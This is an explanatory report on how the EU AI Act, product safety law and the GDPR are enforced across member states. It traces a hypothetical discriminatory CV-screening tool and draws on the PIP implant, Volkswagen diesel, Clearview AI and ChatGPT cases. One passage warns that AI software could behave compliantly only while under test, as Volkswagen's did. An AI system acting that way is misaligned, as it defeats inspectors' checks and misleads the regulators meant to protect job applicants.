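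The vendor's records of how it tested the tool for bias would be much better evidence, but the AI Act does not yet require the vendor to keep them. In Ireland an applicant normally has six months to take a discrimination claim to the Workplace Relations Commission, which decides such cases. Somebody rejected in December 2026 would therefore normally have to file by June 2027, about six months before the high-risk duties begin.

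Even a complaint made in 2028 could fail because the tool is too old. The exemption for existing systems covers later copies as well as those already sold. According to the European Union's recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, provided that its design has not changed significantly since. Vendors often change their software, so the authority may have to start by checking the tool's version history. It is unclear how the authority should treat a tool whose own code has stayed the same while the American company replaced the underlying model.

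### How rights bodies obtain documents

An equality body that takes up her case may want the vendor's technical documentation. Under the original Article 77 of the AI Act, it could request such documents itself and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Since July 2026, it has had to ask the market surveillance authority, which must provide access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the vendor or the employer. The two bodies must also cooperate closely and help each other.

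The change helps because the market surveillance authority may already have the documents and is more likely to understand them, and a small vendor does not have to answer the same questions several times. But the rights body now depends on another authority, and "without undue delay" is not a fixed deadline.

Under the European Union's recitals, however, rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. Data protection authorities have strong powers of this kind under the GDPR. The new procedure could matter more to equality bodies, whose powers depend more on national law.

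If the documents do not show whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The test might compare how the tool ranks pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break. Under Article 77, the authority "shall organise the testing" within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. The Irish law has weaker wording. It requires the authority to consider the request and explain what it proposes to do, and to organise a test only if it has proposed that one is required. The EU rule should prevail if the two conflict, but an equality body might have to argue this before it gets a test.

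The Irish law also requires a rights body that makes an Article 77 request to inform the market surveillance authority. This requirement made sense under the old procedure, but the authority now receives the request itself. The Irish law is dated 21 July 2026, three days before the EU published its amendment.

Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code in the documents they obtain, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. The equality body must follow the same confidentiality rules, so even if it learns how the tool scores career breaks, it may not be free to give the applicant a copy of the file. The limits are tighter when a police force develops its own high-risk system. The documentation stays on the force's premises, and only officials with security clearance may read it.

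Irish officials who break these rules without a reasonable excuse commit an offence, which could make them too cautious about sharing. The Oireachtas expressly allowed staff of the Irish AI office to disclose confidential information to another public authority to cooperate with it. The exceptions for the regulators' staff don't expressly include this, although they cover disclosures that are part of the staff's work, that their authority approves or that the law permits. Sharing documents with rights bodies should be safe because Article 77 requires it, but informal warnings to another regulator are less clearly allowed.

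### What a coordinator can order

The AI Act does not give the single point of contact any general power over other regulators. The contact point's clearest task, which is new, is to pass on national authorities' requests that the Commission's AI Office take up a case. A country could give its contact point more power, but would have to reconcile this with Article 70, under which each authority acts independently.

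Ireland chose a weak coordinator, its AI office. *Ireland's AI Office is five weeks away* (Kitson, 2026) said the office was due to open on 2 August 2026. The Irish Times reported on 5 August that the government had appointed the office's leadership (*Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026).

The Oireachtas made the office responsible for coordinating the regulators "to encourage consistent implementation". The office supports joint investigations, helps regulators find technical and legal expertise, and must set up a forum where they exchange information. None of these functions includes ordering a regulator to open a case or hand one over, and no section of the law deals specifically with settling disputes between regulators. The inspectors who can investigate the vendor belong to the market surveillance authorities.

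The office's main strength is information. Regulators must send it copies of serious incident reports, and it keeps a register of these incidents and of banned practices. It could notice that two regulators are looking at similar hiring tools, or that neither has acted. The minister can also give the office more functions by order, so the government could strengthen it somewhat without a new law.

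Irish regulators may also sign cooperation agreements with each other, with the office or with rights bodies. Each agreement must allow a regulator to stand back from a matter if it is satisfied that another party is dealing with it. This is a sensible answer to the waiting gap, because a regulator may not stand back merely because another might act. But the agreements are voluntary, and a regulator that breaks one can still use its powers validly. If the data protection authority and the hiring authority disagree about who should go first, they must settle it between themselves.

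Under the Dutch draft law, the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate would be joint coordinators. This suits the CV-screening tool, which raises questions about both personal data and technology, but the two could deadlock if they disagree and neither can overrule the other. The draft was not binding in mid-June 2026, and the GDPR is still the data protection authority's surest way to investigate a Dutch employer's tool.

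Germany's government planned a coordination and competence centre inside the Bundesnetzagentur to lend other authorities AI expertise and help them interpret the Act consistently. The binding part of the design is the law's division of responsibilities, which by default gives unassigned cases to the Bundesnetzagentur. This default helps less in a dispute with one of the 16 states, because a federal agency cannot normally give orders to a state authority. The bill did include a tie-break for federal tax authorities, in the finance ministry's favour.

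It is unclear whether any of the three coordinators has handled a disputed case yet, and they may get few such cases before the high-risk duties begin. For now, the German default looks like the most useful of these arrangements for someone whose complaint no regulator wants to take. Ireland's office is best placed to see what its regulators are doing.

### From investigation to decision

If the applicant's complaint reaches the right authority in 2028 and the tool is not exempt, the authority can demand the vendor's documentation and the data it used to train and test the tool. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and its other checks have not been enough. The case could be delayed again if the answer depends on information about the American model, since the authority may have to ask the Commission's AI Office for help getting it.

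If the authority finds that the tool presents a risk and breaks the rules, it must order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall it, with a deadline of no more than 15 working days. A fine takes longer. The Central Bank has its own rules on fines, but under the procedure the Oireachtas laid down for most regulators, the authority refers the case to an independent adjudicator, whose decision takes effect only when the High Court confirms it. These steps protect companies from a regulator acting as both investigator and judge, but give a well-funded company more opportunities to delay.

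The vendor might point out that a regulator had already looked at its tool in a sandbox, which the AI Act requires countries to offer. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that taking part does not create a presumption that a system complies. But it can protect a vendor that followed the regulators' guidance in good faith from fines. This protection extends to data protection law only if the data protection authority was actively involved. Irish law requires the AI office to bring that authority into any sandbox that uses personal data, which reduces the risk that a regulator will punish the vendor for something another regulator approved.

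The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a vendor with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. An order to fix or withdraw the tool may therefore matter more to the vendor than the fine. A large employer that broke its own duties as deployer would face the higher of the two amounts.

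Neither the order nor the fine would compensate the applicant. She would have to claim compensation under equality or data protection law, and the six-month time limit for her discrimination claim would have started when the employer rejected her.

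## Product safety law: how one country's finding binds the others

The vendor in the Irish example may also sell its CV-screening tool in Spain and Germany. If the Irish authority orders the vendor to withdraw the tool, Spain and Germany have to decide what to do about it on their own markets. The AI Act handles this with a procedure the EU developed for physical products such as toys and machines. Any country can act against a product sold on its territory, and if nobody objects in time, the other countries must act too.

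### Powers, mutual assistance and databases

This procedure is based on the European Union's Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). The regulation also applies to AI systems, so AI authorities have the same basic powers as authorities that inspect toys. They can demand documents, inspect business premises without warning, buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. For example, an inspector could pose as an employer, subscribe to the CV-screening tool and feed it invented CVs. The AI Act allows authorities to inspect and take samples remotely, which suits software that runs on a distant server.

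If a vendor's records are in Ireland and a Spanish authority cannot get them itself, it can ask the Irish authority, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days. The Spanish authority can also ask it to take enforcement measures in Ireland, but those have no fixed deadline. The Irish authority may refuse either request if the Spanish authority has not supported it well enough, or if complying would "substantially impair" its own work. An understaffed authority therefore has a lawful reason to refuse, and a staff shortage in the vendor's home country can delay a case elsewhere. The Spanish authority remains responsible for its own investigation and can still restrict the tool in Spain.

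Authorities can also test products together. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) points to two existing programmes, one for product safety and one for compliance with other product rules. The AI Act provides for joint investigations of high-risk AI that presents a serious risk in at least two countries, with support from the Commission's AI Office. A network of national and Commission officials sets common priorities, but it can only make recommendations.

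Two databases connect the authorities. The Information and Communication System for Market Surveillance (ICSMS) holds the records of in-depth checks, including test reports, corrective action and other countries' objections. Entering a ban in ICSMS also counts as formally notifying the other countries. Safety Gate is a rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. The European Commission (2026) lists choking, strangulation and damage to hearing as examples of the risks Safety Gate covers. These are physical injuries, so an alert about a tool that ranks mothers too low would be unusual.

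### From a national finding to an EU-wide restriction

Articles 79 to 81 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, set out how a case moves from one country to the rest. A case begins when an authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system against the whole Act and brings in the country's equality body or another rights body if rights are at risk. There is no deadline for this evaluation.

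If the system breaks the rules, the provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority orders it to fix or withdraw the system. The provider then has at most 15 working days to comply, or less if the safety law for that kind of product sets a shorter period. If the problem extends beyond the country, the authority must tell the Commission and the other countries what it found and ordered. The provider must also correct every copy it has sold in the EU, so a cooperative provider would fix the system in Spain and Germany without their authorities having to act.

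If the vendor does not comply, the Irish authority must provisionally restrict or ban the tool in Ireland and notify the Commission and the other countries, which have three months to object. If no one objects, the Irish measure counts as justified and authorities elsewhere must restrict the tool without undue delay. If another authority objects, or the Commission believes that the measure breaks EU law, the Commission consults the Irish authority and the vendor and decides whether the measure is justified. It must decide within six months of the original notification, so an objection on the last day leaves it only three months. If it approves the measure, every country must restrict the tool, and if it rejects the measure, Ireland must lift it.

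The periods are shorter for practices that the Act bans, with 30 days to object and 60 days for the Commission to decide. The table applies the deadlines to an imaginary case in 2028, in which the authority orders a fix as soon as it can, gives the vendor the full 15 working days, and notifies the other countries a week after the vendor misses that deadline.

| Step | High-risk rules | Banned practice |
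|---|---|---|
| Irish authority tells the vendor what it plans to order | 4 September 2028 | 4 September 2028 |
| Authority issues the order | 18 September | 18 September |
| Vendor's time to comply runs out | 9 October | 9 October |
| Ireland bans the tool provisionally and notifies the others | 16 October | 16 October |
| Time for objections runs out | 16 January 2029 | 15 November |
| Commission's deadline, if somebody objects | 16 April 2029 | 15 December |

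A disputed case would take about seven and a half months after the evaluation, or a little over three months for a banned practice. Employers in Spain could keep using the tool for much of that time, but the Spanish authority would not have to wait to act. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, authorities must presume a product is non-compliant once another country has decided that it is, unless an authority's own investigation shows otherwise.

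A vendor may also claim that its system is not high-risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a common format. Article 80 lets an authority check this claim. If the claim is wrong, the authority sets its own deadline for the vendor to comply, and the case then goes to the other countries through the same procedure. The authority must fine a vendor that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

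The procedure has two weak points. The Act sets no consequence if the Commission misses its deadline, and an "EU-wide" restriction still depends on 27 countries to carry it out. A country without a working authority could neither object to the Irish finding nor enforce it.

### How much authorities check

None of these deadlines starts until an authority checks a product, and authorities check very few. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that they checked 102 products per million EU inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 in 2023. That is about 46,000 products across the EU. If CMS's count of roughly 2,000 market surveillance authorities is right, the average authority checks around 23 products a year. The Commission calls market surveillance "insufficient" and national performance "uneven".

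Customs officers checked 203 of every million imports for product compliance in 2022, but only 82 in 2024. Ashton attributes the fall to the growing number of shipments. The number of low-value parcels entering the EU more than tripled over those two years, from 1.4 billion to 4.6 billion.

The European Commission's *Market surveillance* scoreboard compares countries by their investigations and the violations they found, but not by their numbers of inspectors, so it is hard to tell an understaffed authority from an inactive one. The Commission warns that some countries probably underreported their work in the early years, so part of the growth in reported work since 2019 may be due to better record-keeping.

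When authorities do check products, they find many problems. In spring 2025, they examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces and judged 55% non-compliant. Of those they tested in laboratories, 84% were dangerous. These figures are a poor guide to products in general because the authorities chose goods they already suspected. In a 2026 check of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, 42% lacked required safety information, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026).

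Authorities sent a record 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate in 2025, 13% more than the year before, according to the European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026). Mazzantini (2026) reports 5,794 follow-up actions, or about 1.2 per alert in a system of 30 countries. That is lower than one might expect if a finding in one country regularly led the others to act, but many products are sold in only a few countries, so a low number of follow-ups is not always a failure.

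More direct evidence shows that an alert does not always keep a product off the market. In an earlier check of online listings, with results published in July 2025, authorities found 16 offers of products already reported to Safety Gate. In six cases, a product reappeared after a large marketplace had removed it. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, also found in a 2020 report on energy-efficiency rules that limitations of the ICSMS database made it less useful for sharing inspection results.

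### The PIP breast implants

Notified bodies are assessors that certify some products before sale. The manufacturer pays them to assess the product or the way it is made. Their certificates are valid throughout the EU, so one assessor's mistake can allow a dangerous product to be sold in every member state.

TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). From 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial-grade silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit in advance, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or tested the implants. Invoices might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical-grade gel for the number of implants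 it sold.

The fraud went undetected for nine years, until the French medicines regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. The regulator stopped sales at once, and its British counterpart warned surgeons within days. By then, about 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany for €40,000. In *Schmitt* (case C-219/15), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a patient could claim damages. Germany's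 highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In France, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. The certificate was valid across the EU, but a patient's chance of compensation depended on where she sued.

The rules for medical devices are now stricter. Notified bodies must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples, including for devices that contain AI. The AI Act's own procedure requires periodic audits, but they need not be unannounced. No notified body checks hiring tools, because the vendor assesses its own compliance. The first outsider to examine the CV-screening tool may therefore be a market surveillance authority responding to a complaint.

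### The diesel affair

In the EU, cars need a government authority's approval before sale, and approval in one member country is valid in all of them. Volkswagen installed software that detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and turned its pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. About 8.5 million of the affected cars were in the EU, and Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority had approved many of them.

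The discovery came from the United States, where researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat emissions tests. EU law had banned such software since 2007, but a European Parliament inquiry found that no authority in the EU had searched for it before September 2015.

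The approval system gave authorities little reason to search. A carmaker could choose which country to seek approval in, and it paid the technical services that ran the tests. Other countries depended on the approving authority to withdraw an approval, and an authority that did so could hurt one of its country's largest employers. It is hard to tell how much this motive mattered, because the official test, which took place only in a laboratory, was also weak. But the Commission's researchers had reported since 2011 that diesel cars polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory, so the authorities had grounds to look further.

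In 2016 German officials challenged Italy's approval of some Fiat models, reporting that the cars cut back their exhaust treatment after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test lasted. Italy disputed the finding. The Commission mediated between the two governments and then opened an infringement procedure against Italy in May 2017, but it could not order a recall itself.

Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, gave the Commission that power. It can now test cars, order EU-wide recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also reviews the work of national approval authorities. Countries must keep approval separate from market surveillance and carry out at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, or 50 checks for two million registrations.

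The AI Act sets no minimum number of checks. It also gives the Commission no comparable power to start a case against a provider, except for systems that the AI Office supervises. The Commission can rule on a national measure, but only after a country has taken one. Home bias is less of a danger for hiring tools than it was for cars, since a vendor needs no government approval and any country where it sells can investigate. It could still matter if the evidence is in the vendor's home country and the authority there is slow to help.

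### What carries over to AI

Fixing software is easier than fixing most products. Removing a PIP implant takes surgery, and Volkswagen owners had to bring their cars to a garage. A vendor that runs its CV-screening tool on its own servers can correct or disable it for every customer in a day.

The same flexibility makes it harder to apply a finding in other countries. The Irish authority may test a version that the vendor has replaced by the time the German authority reads the report. The vendor can then argue that the finding concerns a different product. Under the AI Act, a change counts as a "substantial modification" if the vendor did not plan for it in its original assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. Deciding whether a change qualifies takes technical work, and an authority in another country may have to repeat the tests. Software can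 also comply with the rules only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's did, so inspectors would need test CVs that the vendor cannot recognise.

Harm to rights is harder to see than a ruptured implant, because it often shows only when somebody compares many decisions. The harm may also differ between countries. A tool that penalises career breaks could disadvantage women most where they take much longer parental leave than men, and employers may adjust the tool's settings. Another country could therefore reasonably object to the Irish finding even if the Irish authority made no mistake. Under the Act, the Commission must either approve or reject the national measure, which suits a toxic toy better than a system that discriminates only in some countries.

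Rights bodies also lose influence when a case reaches the Commission. The national authority must cooperate with them during its evaluation, but when countries disagree, the Act only requires the Commission to consult the authority and the companies involved, so the equality body that best understood the applicant's complaint has no guaranteed part in the decision.

Some high-risk systems may harm rights even though they meet every requirement. Article 82 lets an authority order the provider to remove the risk, after consulting the rights body. This power is valuable for AI because technical standards may not anticipate every form of discrimination. The Commission then reviews the measure, but it has no deadline for doing so.

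The product model's main advantage is that no country has to wait for the vendor's home authority, as it often must under data protection law's lead-authority system. One capable authority can start a process that protects people across the EU, and its finding stands if the others don't object. But a mistaken finding can also spread because no other authority checked it.

The main argument against the model is that it depends on detection, which has been weak even for physical products. The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society before the EU institutions, concluded in April 2026 that the problems lie in enforcement, not in the rules, according to Ashton. The figures on checks support much of that view, but the diesel affair does not, because in that case the law left the Commission without the power to act. The Committee's *Evaluation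 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance and compliance of products* also recommends that future revisions address the specific characteristics of AI.

The Commission has been preparing a revision, the European Product Act. A September 2026 draft included centralised enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). Kroet reported in *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels* (2026) that the Act would also charge a fee on products entering the EU and give customs officers new digital tools. Central enforcement could help with AI if it covered AI systems, but better customs checks would do nothing about a hiring tool that employers open in a web browser.

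## Data protection law: the lead authority and its delays

Under the GDPR, unlike under product safety law, one national authority leads the investigation of a cross-border case on behalf of all the others, so a company with offices across Europe answers mainly to a single regulator. Lawyers call this the one-stop-shop.

Suppose a retail chain with its European headquarters in Dublin uses the CV-screening tool in all its shops and rejects an applicant in Madrid. She can complain to Spain's data protection authority, but Ireland's will normally investigate, because the retailer decides in Dublin how to use her data.

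### How a case moves through the one-stop-shop

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the lead authority is the one in the country of the company's main establishment. This is usually its central administration in the EU, unless another EU office makes the decisions about personal data. Local cases are an exception. If the complaint concerned only the Madrid shop, or the matter substantially affected people only in Spain, the Spanish authority could handle it unless the Irish authority decided within three weeks to take it over.

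Under Article 60, the Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If it accepts an objection, it sends a revised draft, and the others have two more weeks to object. In a 2025 case about Microsoft's deletion of a customer's account data, one authority objected to the Irish draft, the Irish authority revised it, and all the others accepted the new version.

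If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) under Article 65. The Board decides by a two-thirds majority within one month, or two if the matter is complex. If it cannot reach that majority, it has another two weeks to decide by a simple majority. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling, normally within a month.

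These deadlines are short, but they start only when the draft is ready. The GDPR requires the lead authority to submit its draft "without delay" and sets no limit on how long it may investigate.

In an emergency, Article 66 allows other authorities to take measures on their own territory for up to three months. An authority that wants permanent measures can ask the Board, which must decide within two weeks. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, did this in 2023. In July it temporarily banned Meta from targeting advertising at Norwegians based on their online behaviour without their consent. In October the Board instructed Ireland to impose a lasting ban across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

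### Caseload, disputes and fines

Authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and issued 572 final decisions through the one-stop-shop, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Mondaq's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report* gives a figure of 350 new cases for 2024. These numbers suggest that authorities are finishing routine cases, but they do not prove that the backlog is shrinking, because one case can produce several decisions.

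The large cases against technology companies are harder, and many go to Ireland because Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok have their European headquarters there. The Irish Data Protection Commission reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it has been the lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints since May 2018, two thirds of them lodged in other countries. It had concluded 1,519 by the end of 2025, which left about 400 open. In 2025 it received 315 and concluded 208, so the backlog grew. It also had 53 cross-border inquiries open.

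Large inquiries take years. In the four below, the final decision came 32 to 55 months after the inquiry began or, in Facebook's case, after the original complaint.

| Irish case | Start and decision | What the EDPB changed | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: information given to users | December 2018 to August 2021 | Required a higher fine than the draft's €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook: legal basis for targeted advertising | May 2018 to December 2022 | Rejected the legal basis that the draft had accepted, and required a higher fine than the draft's €28–36 million | €210 million |
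| Meta: transfers of data to the United States | August 2020 to May 2023 | Required a fine, which the draft had not included | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok: transfers of data to China | September 2021 to April 2025 | Nothing, because no dispute reached it | €530 million |

The Board settled nine disputes under Article 65 between 2020 and 2023. Eight concerned Irish drafts, and the Board required at least some change in all nine. Authorities issue hundreds of decisions each year, so disputes are rare, but they have arisen in some of the most important cases.

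The Board adopted no binding decisions in 2025, which it takes as a sign that authorities are agreeing more. That may be true, but they also had few chances to disagree. Ireland completed four large-scale inquiries that year, and only one, the TikTok inquiry, was cross-border.

Ireland accounted for about 46% of the €1.16 billion in fines that European data protection authorities imposed in 2025, almost entirely because of the TikTok fine. The Irish authority collects fines much more slowly than it imposes them. It has imposed €4.04 billion since 2018 but collected only €125,000 in 2025, all from a public education body in Dublin that had suffered a data breach.

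The comparison makes collection look worse than it is, because TikTok's appeal was still pending and an Irish court must confirm every fine before the authority can collect it. But the delays can last years. The EU's Court of Justice did not rule until February 2026 on whether WhatsApp could challenge a decision the EDPB had made in July 2021. Meta's challenges to EDPB decisions from 2022 and 2023 were also still open when the EDPB compiled its list.

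### The Irish authority's defence

Critics have long accused Ireland's data protection authority of being slow, and of being lenient towards companies that employ many people in the country. Helen Dixon, who headed the authority until 2024, defended its pace by saying it had to follow fair procedures in cases that companies were likely to challenge in court.

The Data Protection Commission now also points to its workload. New cases of all kinds rose by 45% in 2025, which it acknowledges directly affected how quickly it responded. Many people used AI to write their complaints, which added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork. Its budget rose by only about 4%, to €29 million, and it ended the year with 295 staff.

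The lead authority also faces litigation. In October 2025, it issued a preliminary draft decision in a case that began in 2018, when one person asked Meta for their data. Meta went to court that December to challenge even the preliminary draft.

Lawsuits by technology companies and the need to consult other countries don't explain all the delays. The authority opened an inquiry into a ransomware attack on an Irish hospital laboratory in October 2019 and finished its inquiry reports in March 2021, but sent the health service a draft decision only in December 2025. This was a purely domestic case against a public body, so staff shortages or the authority's own priorities seem more likely causes.

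The authority has also concluded 79% of the cross-border complaints it leads. Most of the complaints it concluded in 2025 ended in an amicable settlement, and only six ended in a formal decision. A settlement can be the best outcome for someone who only wants a copy of their data. It is less useful to the applicant in Madrid if she suspects the retailer's ranking is unfair to thousands of others, because it would not establish whether the retailer broke the law.

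### Clearview AI: several authorities and no payment

A company without an establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each country can investigate how the company treats people there, much as under product safety law. The best-known example is Clearview AI, an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sold police forces a tool for identifying people from a picture.

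In May 2021, privacy groups complained about Clearview to authorities in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom. Clearview said at the time that it did not operate in the EU (Fortune, 2021). The authorities decided that their laws applied anyway, because Clearview was processing the faces of people in their countries.

| Country | Fine announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
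| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

Austria's authority also found that Clearview had broken the law but did not fine it. The EU fines total about €96 million, or just over €100 million with the additional Dutch penalty.

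Clearview has paid none of the EU fines, according to Max Schrems's privacy group, noyb, and CyberInsider reports that the company continued processing Europeans' data. In Britain, Clearview appealed its fine. A tribunal overturned it in 2023 because it considered the case outside the regulator's jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that the case would return to the lower tribunal, although Clearview could still seek permission to appeal.

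In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR allows countries to create criminal penalties for some violations, and Austria has done so. If prosecutors take the case and win, executives could go to prison or be held personally liable, particularly if they travel to Europe.

A lead authority would have spared the others from investigating Clearview's database, but it would have had the same trouble collecting a fine from a company with no offices or bank accounts in Europe. Regulators have had more success with Clearview's users. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 because officers had used the tool unlawfully. The AI Act now bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, which gives national authorities another legal ground for acting against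 such a company but doesn't ensure that a foreign company will pay.

### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI also had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 20 March 2023, a bug exposed some users' data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, read about it in the press and on 30 March temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The Garante did not need Article 66 because there was no lead authority to defer to.

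The ban had quick results. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift it if OpenAI made a list of changes, including running a public information campaign, and the service returned at the end of the month. The EDPB also set up a task force on ChatGPT in April so that national authorities could share information about their investigations, but the task force could not investigate or fine anyone. In 2025 the EDPB extended the task force's mandate to generative AI, and it exchanges information on companies without an establishment in Europe.

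OpenAI founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, four days after the data breach. It reported the breach to the Irish authority, believing that Ireland would tell the other authorities, according to Data Protection Report's *The EDPB Opinion on training AI models using personal data* (2025). The Garante later treated this as a failure to notify Italy, since OpenAI had no Irish establishment on the day of the breach.

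On 26 January 2024 the Garante sent OpenAI its formal allegations. Less than three weeks later, on 15 February, the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority. The Garante sent Ireland the files on violations it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Besides the unreported breach, it found that OpenAI had:

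- not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data before it began
- told people too little about how it used their data
- had no system for checking users' ages
- not carried out the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate". OpenAI appealed, and a civil court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

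The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which says that if a company sets up its main EU establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to that country's authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to ongoing violations, because the opinion said it was "mainly" about those. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It also objected that, under the Garante's approach, jurisdiction would be unclear until it was settled whether each violation was over. Other national authorities had already sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

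The court's rule is easy to apply because it depends on two dates, but it may leave some conduct without a regulator. *Establish, Then Escape*, an article by legal scholars, argues that the judgment took the case from Italy without showing that Ireland could punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If Ireland cannot, perhaps no authority can punish violations committed during ChatGPT's launch. The article also discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that about a dozen authorities are investigating in parallel because it has no EU establishment. By the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all those cases by getting an establishment recognized in one EU country before the authorities decide them.

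This would be a legal gap of the kind described at the start, but it may not exist. The 2019 opinion assumes that the new lead authority can continue the case, and the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects Ireland to examine the Italian allegations (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). Ireland can probably at least examine what happened to users in Ireland, since each authority was responsible for its own territory at the time. The EU's Court of Justice could settle the wider question if a national court referred it.

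The Irish authority has been less confrontational so far. None of the three new inquiries it lists for 2025 concerns OpenAI, although one concerns the training of X's Grok models. *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*, by the law firm Maples Group, describes the authority's work on OpenAI that year as continued "regulatory engagement". Such discussions can improve a product without a fine, but they do not produce a public decision on whether the training was lawful. The lasting results of the Italian case are therefore mostly the changes OpenAI made in April 2023, when the Garante could still act alone.

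### The procedural regulation of 2025

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases with a regulation on GDPR procedure, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it in November 2025, and it will apply from 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025).

The regulation limits how long the lead authority can investigate. The authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and can take up to 12 months more in a complex case. In straightforward cases that use simplified cooperation, the limit is 12 months.

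Objections, a ruling by the Board and a final decision take further time. A complex case that goes to the Board could therefore take about two years and eight months, even if everyone meets their deadlines. That is about as long as the WhatsApp case took. The new limits would have saved perhaps a year or more in the TikTok case and nearly two years in the Facebook case.

Authorities will also apply the same test for whether a complaint is admissible, so a complaint that Spain accepts should not fail in Ireland because of a missing detail. Mondaq's *Looking Forward to GDPR Enforcement* explains that they will be able to close a complaint early if the violation has stopped, although the complainant can object. As with a settlement, the retailer could then delete the Madrid applicant's ranking and keep using the tool on everyone else.

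*A missed opportunity for enforcement* (2025), from the digital rights network EDRi, warned that the final text might entrench old problems and create new ones. The new deadlines apply only to proceedings that begin after the start date, so they will not help with Ireland's existing backlog. They also do not shorten the court cases that follow a decision, which are the main obstacle to collecting the largest fines.

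### What the AI Act gains and loses without a lead authority

The AI Act names no lead national authority, so a slow regulator in the vendor's home country cannot hold up everyone else in the same way.

Vendors also gain less from choosing a lenient country under the AI Act than under the GDPR. ADVANT Nctm calls the choice of where to establish a company, and how quickly to obtain recognition there, a "strategic lever" under the GDPR. A vendor that moved its headquarters from Madrid to Dublin during an AI Act investigation would not take the case away from the Spanish market surveillance authority. It is hard to say how much leniency has affected GDPR cases. Ireland has imposed some of the largest fines in Europe, but several were that large only because other countries objected to its draft decisions.

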